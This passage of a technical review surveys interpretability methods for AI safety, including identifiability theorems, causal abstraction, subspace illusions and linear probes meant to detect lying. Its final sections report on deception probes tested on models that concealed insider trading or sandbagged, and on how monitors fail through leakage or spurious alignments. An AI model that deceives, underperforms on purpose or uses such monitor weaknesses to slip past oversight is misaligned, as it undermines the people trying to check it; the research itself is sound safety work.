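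Suppose another model fits the observations equally well but uses different coordinates ẑ. Zheng, Feng and colleagues prove that this model must have at least as many relevant coordinates as there are truly relevant variables, but it can easily have more. For example, if ẑ₁ = z₁, ẑ₂ = z₂ + z₃ and ẑ₃ = z₃, the outcome g = z₁² + z₂ becomes ẑ₁² + ẑ₂ − ẑ₃, so all three coordinates are relevant although only two of the true variables are. A model trained to represent everything may therefore spread a task over too many coordinates, some of which may contain irrelevant variables.

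This result requires the task to depend on its variables in varied ways. In the example, the row is (0, 1, 0) when z₁ = 0 and (2, 1, 0) when z₁ = 1, and neither is a multiple of the other. If the task were g = z₁ + z₂, the row would always be (1, 1, 0). A model with the coordinate ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂ would then need only that coordinate, even though the task depends on two variables. The theorem therefore excludes tasks that are linear in two or more variables. This could make the theorem hard to apply to language models, because their next-token scores are linear in the last layer's activations. The theorem also requires that certain coincidences in the values of the derivatives do not occur, a condition that the paper argues almost always holds.

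#### How sparsity isolates the group

Theorem 2 also requires the second model's Jacobian to have no more nonzero entries than the true one. The relevant coordinates are then an invertible function of only the truly relevant variables, so the variables that the task depends on are recovered as a block.

The proof has four main steps:

1. Both models fit the same observations, so an invertible map connects z to ẑ, and the chain rule connects their Jacobians.
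2. Because the task responds in varied ways, no true dependence can disappear. Every nonzero entry in the true Jacobian has a counterpart in the other, after some reordering of the columns.
3. The limit on sparsity leaves no room for extra entries, so the two supports match exactly.
4. If a relevant variable depended on one of the coordinates outside the group, that coordinate would affect the task and would have to be inside the group. The relevant variables therefore depend only on the relevant coordinates, and since the whole map is invertible, the reverse is also true.

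The mixture with z₂ + z₃ exceeds the limit because it has three nonzero entries, while the ground truth has two. Replacing z₁ and z₂ with their sum and difference stays within the limit, so the theorem does not rule it out.

The paper also concludes in its published proof that the coordinates outside the group contain no relevant variables. That step treats relevant and irrelevant variables as independent, although the paper states elsewhere that it doesn't assume independence. The step can fail even when they are independent. For example, a model with ẑ₁ = z₁, ẑ₂ = z₂ and ẑ₃ = z₂ + z₃ meets the limit because the task still depends on exactly two coordinates, but ẑ₃ contains the relevant variable z₂.

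Theorem 2 as stated doesn't need the faulty step, but the gap matters for editing the recovered variables. An engineer who reads ẑ₂ gets only z₂, but raising ẑ₂ by 1 while holding ẑ₃ fixed lowers z₃ = ẑ₃ − ẑ₂ by 1. So even when a recovered group is safe to read, editing it may change other variables unless the coordinates outside the group are also free of the relevant variables. The content block recovered from pairs of photographs has the same limitation, because the guarantee covers only the content.

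#### What the experiments tested

Zheng, Feng and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on simulated data in which a fifth of the latent variables were relevant. The variables it recovered predicted the relevant ones well and the irrelevant ones poorly, as the theorem implies. For the timetable of tasks, their method outperformed three others on synthetic sequences of 8 to 20 steps, though its accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer or contained more tasks. On videos of athletes with overlapping interactions, it reached a mean average precision of 0.25 out of 1, while no competing method exceeded 0.12.

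They also trained an image generator on pictures of cats, with tasks such as "wearing a hat". Adding a hat changed little else when the model was trained with the sparsity penalty, but also changed the cat's colour when it was trained without the penalty. Nobody knows the true latent variables of these pictures, so the researchers judged the results by eye.

None of these experiments involved a large language model, and several features of the theorem would make it hard to apply to one. It assumes infinite data and a model that fits them perfectly. It describes what a new estimator would recover if researchers trained it with the right penalty, so it gives no guarantee about the coordinates of an existing network. The limit on sparsity refers to the true number of dependencies, which is unknown, so in practice researchers have to choose the strength of the penalty.

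The theorem also requires tasks whose outcomes someone can observe or infer. A developer can record whether a model refused a request, so the variables behind refusal are plausible candidates for identification. When a model hides its deception, the developer has no outcome to record, as with the disguised theft in the SmartVault example.

### Mixing inside the group and leakage from outside

Whether block recovery is good enough depends on how the method mixes the variables within the block. In the earlier example, t is the degree to which a model takes a statement to be false and s is its confidence. If t = 3 and s = 1, a method might recover them as their sum and difference, (4, 2).

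A monitor that raises an alarm when t + s exceeds 3.5 works on these coordinates because the first one is that sum. Editing is harder. Suppose an engineer wants to lower t from 3 to 1 while keeping s at 1. Lowering the first coordinate from 4 to 2 gives t = (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and s = (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so the edit lowers t by only half the intended amount and also removes the model's confidence. The correct edit lowers both coordinates by 2, to (2, 0), but the engineer can't work that out without knowing how the method mixed the variables.

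Some labelled examples would reveal a mix this simple, but Theorem 2 allows any invertible mix, including curved ones. With a curved mix, the correct edit might differ from one activation to the next, and the monitor might need a curved boundary instead of a threshold.

Leakage from an irrelevant variable is a worse problem for the monitor. Suppose the first coordinate is t + s + m and the second is still t − s. The statement with t = 3 and s = 1 should set off the alarm, but on a topic with m = −2 its coordinates are (2, 2). A statement with t = 2, s = 0 and m = 0 has the same coordinates but should not set off the alarm. A monitor that uses only these coordinates cannot classify both statements correctly.

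Testing might not reveal the fault either. If every test statement is on a topic with m = 0, the monitor will score perfectly and then fail when the topic changes. Block recovery rules out this kind of failure, as long as the theorem's assumptions still hold for the new topics. This helps a safety team that only wants to raise an alarm.

### Variables of the world and variables of the model

Identifiability theorems for text or images usually show how to recover variables of the world that produced the data, but a safety team needs variables of the model. To detect lying, for example, the team needs to know whether the model represents a statement as false, which can differ from whether the statement is false. The two agree when the model is well informed, but a mistaken model can output a false statement without lying because it represents the statement as true.

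Applying the theorems to activations brings them closer to the model, but the latent variables must then be interpreted carefully. Rajendran and colleagues assume only that concepts form flat surfaces in the space of latent variables, not that these variables are the true process that generated the data. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues start from properties of the text, such as its language, and assume that the activations encode them. In both cases, a method might perfectly recover a variable that the model represents but never uses.

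Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the world to the model through its training task. They suppose that hidden concepts c generate both a text x and its next token. If a model predicts the next token perfectly, and the concepts affect different tokens in sufficiently varied ways, then its representation of the text is approximately

A log p(c | x) + k,

where A is an invertible matrix, k is a constant vector and p(c | x) lists the probabilities of the concepts given the text. On this account, a linear probe can work because the probabilities of concepts are already present in the representation in linear form.

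The result has two limits. First, the representation needs about as many dimensions as there are combinations of concepts. Twelve yes-or-no concepts have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which is the width of a model like Llama-3-8B. Second, the approximation is close only when the text almost determines the concepts. Liu and colleagues mention that a sentence may not show the speaker's intent, so the guarantee is weakest for some of the variables that matter most for detecting deception. That intent also belongs to whoever wrote the text, and may be unrelated to the model's own aims.

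In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) make no assumptions about the world. They ask how much two models must have in common if their next-token probabilities match after every text. A model computes these probabilities from the products f(x)·g(y), where f(x) represents the text and g(y) represents a token. Only differences between the token vectors affect the probabilities. If all token vectors have the same second entry, one model could therefore represent a text as (2, 5) and another could represent it as (2, −100), with identical outputs.

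Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same output probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect those probabilities. The other parts can differ in any way. An investigator with access to the activations could still read the second entry in the example, but could not discover it by testing the model's outputs. If every dimension affects the outputs and the two models have the same width, a linear map connects the whole representations.

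The title refers to a consequence of this theorem. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and a model's odds of answering "yes" depend linearly on its representation of the text alone. Under suitable conditions, this linear relationship holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them, so if a linear probe for the answer works in one of these models, a linear probe can also be fitted to the others.

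The theorem concerns the answer that the model would give to a question. If the question is whether the text contains a lie, which matters for safety, a model that lies in the text might also lie in its answer. The recovered variable would then resemble the report of the human simulator in the SmartVault example, which gives the expected answer whatever the predictor represents. The theorem also requires models to have exactly the same output probabilities, which separately trained models never do in practice.

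Researchers have to intervene on a variable to learn whether a model uses it. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine an identifiability result with an intervention test. They study how a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their theory simplifies this to a regression problem in which all the tasks vary within a small subspace. Data from enough different tasks identify the subspace up to a rotation, so its individual axes remain arbitrary. When the inputs inside and outside the subspace are correlated, the predictions also contain a leakage term.

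They then tested the idea on Llama-3-8B with prompts that illustrated a relation between pairs of words. Corrupting the examples lowered the model's accuracy. Restoring 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions to their values from the clean prompt recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. When the researchers copied in the values for a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards that relation. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

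This is good evidence that the model identifies the relation using information in a small group of dimensions, even though nobody knows what each dimension means. The evidence comes mainly from the interventions rather than the theorem, which applies to the regression problem. Tang and colleagues say the theorem does not prove how a transformer carries out the task, and they don't claim to have found the full circuit.

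## Does a causal abstraction show that a variable drives behaviour?

Tang and colleagues copied the values of a few dimensions from one run of a model into another and found that the model's answers changed. Causal abstraction makes this kind of experiment stricter. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm that the network might be using. Swapping values inside the network must then change its output exactly as the corresponding swap changes the algorithm's output.

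### Swapping one variable

An example algorithm has three binary inputs, a, b and c. It computes an intermediate variable V = a AND b, then outputs V XOR c, which is 1 when V and c differ.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but replaces V with its value on the source. For the base (1, 1, 0), V is 1 and the output is 1 XOR 0 = 1. For the source (0, 1, 1), V is 0. Replacing V in the base run changes the output to 0 XOR 0 = 0. Both inputs normally give 1, so a network that outputs 0 after the swap isn't just repeating its answer to either input.

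To do the same to a network, the researcher has to know where it holds V. An algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of a network if the network's internal variables divide into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and the state of each group determines the value of its variable. Some internal variables may be left over. Interventions must also match. If I sets whole groups in the network L, τ translates the network's states into those of the algorithm H, and ω translates interventions, then

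τ(L under I) = H under ω(I).

Individual neurons rarely correspond to concepts, so researchers first apply an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function that turns a hidden state h into new coordinates z = φ(h). They then look for the groups among these coordinates.

Suppose a small network has a layer with two neurons, p = V + c and q = V − c, and outputs |q|, which equals V XOR c. The base input gives p = 1 and q = 1, and the source input gives p = 1 and q = −1. Each neuron mixes V and c, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to p + q = 2V and another proportional to p − q = 2c. The table compares three swaps.

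| Coordinate copied from the source | Output in the example (the algorithm gives 0) | Correct outputs over all 64 pairs of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 62.5% |
| q | 1 | 50% |
| p + q, holding p − q fixed | 0 | 100% |

The last column is the *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA). For n tested pairs of a base bᵢ and a source sᵢ,

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ; z_V ← z_V(sᵢ)) = A(bᵢ; V ← V(sᵢ))].

Here N is the network's output, A is the algorithm's, z_V is the group of coordinates assigned to V, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. An IIA score means little without a baseline. The output doesn't depend on p, so swapping p changes nothing, yet the swap scores 62.5%. This is because V has the same value on both inputs in 40 of the 64 pairs, and in those pairs the right result is no change.

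### Distributed alignment search

We could find the rotation above by hand because we knew how the network stored V. For real networks, researchers use distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced to replace brute-force searches over groups of neurons. It works as follows:

1. Write down the algorithm, and choose a layer of the network and the number k of coordinates that will stand for V.
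2. Start with an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the hidden state into z = Rh. The first k coordinates of z are the candidate for V.
3. Pick a base and a source, and run the algorithm with V replaced to get the target output y.
4. Run the network on both inputs, copy the first k coordinates of z from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the remaining layers finish.
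5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make y more probable, that is, to reduce −log p(y) summed over many pairs. The network's own weights stay the same.
6. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to use.

DAS searches for any rotation that makes the swaps succeed, and their success is also the evidence that the variable exists. Most of the disputes below come from this.

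### What a perfect score guarantees

Suppose a researcher aligns V alone in a large network and all 10,000 swaps give the right output. This guarantees that, for each tested pair, moving the chosen coordinates from the source run to the base run makes the network output V(source) XOR c(base).

The result doesn't show how the network carries c. In the two-neuron network, c is encoded in p − q. Another network might carry c through a different layer, or read it from the input just before using it, and get the same score. Someone who only wants to control V can ignore this difference, so partial recovery works as intended for that purpose. But the researcher still hasn't learned how to remove c's influence.

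The score also doesn't show what else the chosen coordinates hold. Imagine that one coordinate stores a + b, and that later layers treat 2 as "V is 1" and anything smaller as "V is 0". Every swap would still give the right output, although the network hasn't computed V at that point. Similarly, the original work on DAS found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, the relation in which one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog", but closer inspection showed that the representation could be broken down into the identities of the words. A coordinate that seems to hold "the model takes this statement to be false" might likewise hold the identity of the statement.

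The swaps also test less than the definition requires. DAS compares only final outputs, and it uses only internal values that real inputs produce. A large model also has too many possible interventions to try them all. In the discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a commenter points out that if an algorithm matches a network on inputs 1 to n, one can build a second network that agrees with the first on those inputs but differs from the algorithm on input n + 1.

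### Which coordinates stay fixed

The effect of a swap, like that of an edit, depends on which other coordinates stay fixed. In the two-neuron network, suppose we describe each state by V and q instead of V and c. If we change V from 1 to 0 in the base run and hold q at 1, the output |q| stays at 1, whereas the algorithm gives 0.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which changes of coordinates preserve causal abstractions. They assume that each concept has its own block of coordinates and that the researcher always sets whole blocks. An abstraction then still holds after any invertible remixing inside the blocks, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, provided the researcher tracks which coordinates belong to which concept. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction built on those blocks, although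 a particular abstraction may still hold. In a small synthetic experiment, they also transferred edits between separately trained autoencoders, and the edits had roughly the same effects.

This supports block recovery, because the mixing left inside each block doesn't matter for interventions on the whole block. However, the theorem requires all the blocks to be separate from each other, which Zheng, Feng and colleagues' guarantee for task-relevant variables doesn't ensure.

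### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as the swaps use only values that real inputs produce. The proof makes five assumptions:

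- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden states lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

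The proof builds φ layer by layer, using the fact that an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table. Each hidden state belongs to a single input, so φ can relabel it as a pair containing the algorithm's value for V and a code for the whole input. A swap combines the source's V with the base's code. If V differs between the two inputs, no ordinary run produces this combination. We can therefore define φ to send it back to any hidden state, including one that yields the output the algorithm predicts, so φ itself performs all of the algorithm's computation.

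A map may exist but be impossible to learn, so the researchers also trained some maps. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal within each pair, written (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). A small network learned this almost perfectly. When the maps were rotations, the IIA for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer represented those variables there. When φ was a flexible neural network, the IIA did not fall. Flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

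One algorithm, which stores the whole vector x₁, scored near 50% with every type of map. A flexible map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a match but was probably too small to learn a general one.

The second task was indirect object identification, in four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task. Flexible maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. In the largest model, which began to master the task around training step 3,000, the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The score for rotations rose roughly as the model's ability did.

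The researchers had trained and tested these maps on the same names. When they tested on new names, even flexible maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, flexible maps remained perfect and rotations still did reasonably well. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some empty alignments.

It doesn't expose all of them, as an experiment with known answers shows. Let P, Q and R each stand for the equality of two vectors. The task is to compute (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R). One algorithm stores P AND Q and, separately, Q AND R. Another stores Q and, separately, P OR R. Both always give the right answer, but they respond differently to swaps. The researchers trained networks to use one algorithm or the other and measured the IIA of both algorithms in the layer where they had placed the variables.

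| Algorithm the network learned to use | IIA of that algorithm, with rotations | IIA of the rival, with rotations | IIA of both, with flexible maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores P AND Q, and Q AND R | 100% | About 75% | Almost equal |
| Stores Q, and P OR R | 100% | About 65% | 100% |

The flexible maps generalised well to test inputs that were new random vectors, but they still fitted an algorithm that the network wasn't trained to use.

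### What a linear map assumes

Restricting φ to rotations makes the score informative again because a rotation can't store a lookup table. It applies the same linear transformation to every input, so an algorithm can fail the test, as the rivals in the results table did. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the restriction removes members of the equivalence class that only a more complicated map would admit.

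It does so by assuming the linear representation hypothesis, that the network stores each variable in its own line, plane or larger flat subspace. The experiment with known algorithms shows that rotations can distinguish rivals when the variables are stored linearly. It doesn't test the assumption itself, because the researchers trained those networks to keep the variables in separate neurons. If a language model stores a variable nonlinearly, DAS may miss it, so a low score would not show that the variable is absent.

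How often this happens is unclear. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though some variables needed more than one dimension. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, however, clearly used non-linear codes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues take the evidence against linearity more seriously, citing work that finds days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle still lies in a plane, so a rotation that isolates the plane can capture it. Researchers still rely on linear maps in practice. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, describes DAS as learning a low-rank orthogonal matrix.

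Both sides accept that causal abstraction needs a rule about which maps to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats that rule as part of what it means for a system to implement a computation. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the constraints from linguistic theory. That might work for grammar but helps little with a variable like deceptive intent. Sutter, Minder and colleagues would decide case by case. They would use linear maps where there is reason to expect that the model stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they have no principled way to set that balance. Researchers had the same unresolved argument about how complex a probe may be.

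### The dispute over subspace illusions

Linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how swapping a linear subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their construction combines two directions at right angles. The first is *disconnected*: it differs between the two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second is *dormant*: it has the same value on both prompts, but changing it would change the output. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector v gives

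patched activation = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v.

Suppose each activation is a pair, with the disconnected coordinate first and the dormant one second. If act_A = (1, 0), act_B = (−1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2, then the projections of the two activations onto v differ by 2/√2, and patching act_B along v gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The dormant coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, so the output changes. A researcher would conclude that the model reads the feature from v, although on ordinary prompts the first coordinate does not affect the output and the second never varies.

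Makelov and colleagues found an example in a model doing indirect object identification. DAS identified a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier circuit analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect in factual recall, where a small edit to a layer's weights can change a model's answer whether or not the layer stores the fact. On the name task, they also found a direction that did carry the position information, which they confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism. They didn't reject DAS altogether, but argued that patching in the residual stream was less prone to the illusion.

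In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

Part of their argument concerns directions that later layers ignore, but these are a poor warning sign, because a faithful representation can depend on a direction that has no effect of its own. The two-neuron network is an example. Its output is |q|, so later layers ignore p. Suppose an earlier layer computes V and adds it to both p and q. A genuine change in V then moves both neurons, as does the swap that scored 100%. If we removed p from the direction because later layers ignore it, we would copy only q, which gives the wrong output in the example.

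### Parasite features

The dispute has since moved from directions the model ignores to directions that are unrelated to each other. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that an alignment can join a direction that separates inputs to a direction that steers outputs, even if the model never uses one to set the other. Both directions may have a function elsewhere in the model. They regard Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case of this.

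They illustrate this with a made-up English rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". Suppose a model has a coordinate g for gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and a separate coordinate n for grammatical number, and that it produces a plural verb when n is above 0. Every test subject is singular, so n = −1. We can also describe the same state with the coordinates g and z = g + n, which makes z = −2 for "man" and z = 0 for "woman". If we copy z = 0 from the run on "woman" into the run on "man" and hold g at −1, then n = z − g = 1. The model produces a plural verb, as the rule predicts, so the rule passes the test.

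The trick works because a general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. Here it reads g + n but changes only n. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it would move g and n equally, from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), leaving the model on the boundary between the two verbs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can produce parasite features whenever the input clusters are tight enough relative to their distance from the threshold for steering, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

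The experiments used a map with only slightly more freedom than a rotation. It rotated the whole hidden state and then applied a general linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. This was enough to make gender appear to control verb number in Pythia-1B. The swaps took place in the residual stream, so working there doesn't guarantee protection against misleading results like this one.

A more worrying case involves a plausible hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it stores a variable for carrying the one. If it does, inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using rotations didn't find such a variable, but a search using the slightly freer map did.

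Two further checks suggest that the alignment was spurious. Deleting the two aligned dimensions left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same after deleting random pairs of dimensions. This isn't conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The same carry signal could also be used to make the model add or subtract numbers other than 10, which would not happen in any sensible method of addition. Llama may still store a carry variable non-linearly.

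They also moved prompts across the plane of the two aligned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. In the parasitic cases, both groups lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that altered the output. A researcher can run this check without knowing the rest of the mechanism, so it is useful for partial recovery.

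How much this matters to a safety team depends on what the team claims. Suppose DAS combines a direction that separates true statements from false ones with an unrelated direction that makes the model hedge. A monitor could still use the first direction to detect false statements, and an engineer could still use the second to control hedging. But the team would be wrong to say that the model hedges *because* it represents a statement as false, and deleting the aligned coordinates might not stop the hedging, much as deleting the "carry" dimensions barely affected addition.

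Another concern is that swaps can push a model into states it never normally reaches. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless cases, which involve only directions that don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. Parasite features can be harder to spot, because the model may often reach the altered state on other inputs.

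### Do two models share an interpretation?

If several algorithms fit one network, it might be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way without specifying how they work. Sun and Toneva attempt this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Their test, called Congruity, makes variants of each model by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own original than to those of the other model, after allowing for linear transformations. In n rounds there are 2n comparisons. If the variant is closer to its own original in s of them, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the variant is always closer to its own original,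 s = 2n and the score is 0. If it is closer half the time, s = n and the score is 1, meaning that the test doesn't distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Models that used the same procedure scored high with each other. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting ones, so the score also reflected broader similarities between procedures.

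On indirect object identification, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different circuits. Sun and Toneva hope researchers can interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one, for example from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B.

The agreement with circuit studies is not fully independent evidence, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to decide which components to alter. If a circuit leaves out a backup pathway, some of the variants may not share the original's interpretation. The comparison also assumes that linear transformations capture what matters about a representation. A high score applies to a whole task, on the sentences tested, so a safety team that had located one variable in a small model would still have to find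 it in the larger one and repeat the swaps there.

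## Does a working probe or steering vector recover the variable?

Swap experiments need a proposed algorithm to test. A safety team that wants to detect or change a single variable more often trains a probe or computes a steering vector, because both need only examples that differ in that variable. A probe works if it predicts the labels, and a steering vector works if it changes the behaviour, but either can do so without corresponding to the variable the team intended.

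### What a linear probe estimates

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation h. Researchers usually fit the weights w and the constant b by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and makes the correct labels as probable as possible. A monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

A common measure of a probe is its AUROC. For a lie detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than lies. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold above which an answer is flagged as a lie, so a probe with a good AUROC can still miss most lies at the threshold chosen.

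A linear probe's accuracy estimates decodability, or how well a linear function of the activation predicts the label on a given set of inputs. Joshi and colleagues mention cases where a probe was accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour.

Linear readouts are easy to come by. Suppose a network holds variables z, and we want t = c·z, a weighted sum of them. If the activation is h = Az for some invertible matrix A, then z = A⁻¹h, and therefore

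t = c·(A⁻¹h) = (A⁻ᵀc)·h,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. The weights w = A⁻ᵀc read t exactly, however thoroughly A has mixed the variables. This is why recovery up to an invertible linear map is enough for a monitor. But a perfect probe for the first variable reveals only one row of A⁻¹, while the direction that raises this variable and no other is a column of A. One row of the inverse isn't enough to work out that column. In the earlier example with coordinates t + m and m, the probe's weights were (1, −1) but the right direction for steering was (1, 0).

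A probe can also recover a variable that the network does not use. If later layers use only the second of those coordinates, the probe still recovers t perfectly, but changing t while holding m fixed never changes the output.

### Control tasks and random networks

By 2019 researchers worried that an accurate probe might have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in a network's training would lead it to represent such labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's label. A probe is more convincing if it does much better on the real task than on the control.

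Amnesic probing, from 2021, tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers delete the activation directions that carry a property and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Worse predictions suggest that something in those directions mattered, though it may not have been the property itself.

Another control runs the same analysis on a network that cannot have learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The equivalent check for a probe compares it with probes trained on randomised copies of the network. If the probes on k of B copies do at least as well as the probe on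 the real network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), so with 100 copies it can't fall below about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to two small language models, BERT and Pythia-160M.

| Variable | Model and null | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, all weights random | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
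| Parts of speech | BERT, all weights random | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better, by a much smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M, random layers but original word vectors | Far better, even before the first layer | Significantly better by the final layers |

For the place names, the score is R², the share of the variation in location that the probe explains. The word vectors that enter the first layer already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the word vectors.

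The information can be present even when a probe fails this test. Random layers still give different words different vectors, so a probe on BERT's averaged activations can probably learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews. A team that only wants to sort reviews can use that probe. The test matters more for a variable like the model's attitude to a statement, because a probe for that variable should not depend on wording. If a lie detector did as well on a randomised network as on the trained one, it would be responding to how the examples were written.

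### Probes for deception

The standard deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fed simple facts to a model as if it had written them, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe learned to use the model's activations to tell which instruction the model had been given. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

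The model wrote neither response and told no lie, so the label records which instruction it was given. The probe nevertheless transferred well to models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging), with AUROCs above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

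The results are worse on other kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, but it was only 0.374 on a dataset in which the model is pressured to misstate facts it knows, so lies there tended to score lower than honest answers.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer, facts and tokens explained less than 3% each. The best single pair of instructions raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this required looking at the test results.

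The activations contained enough information for a probe to succeed. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test dataset, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, though such probes may partly exploit quirks of the data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined the same gap in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios scored 0.606 on sandbagging. One trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869, even though it could use only the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most.

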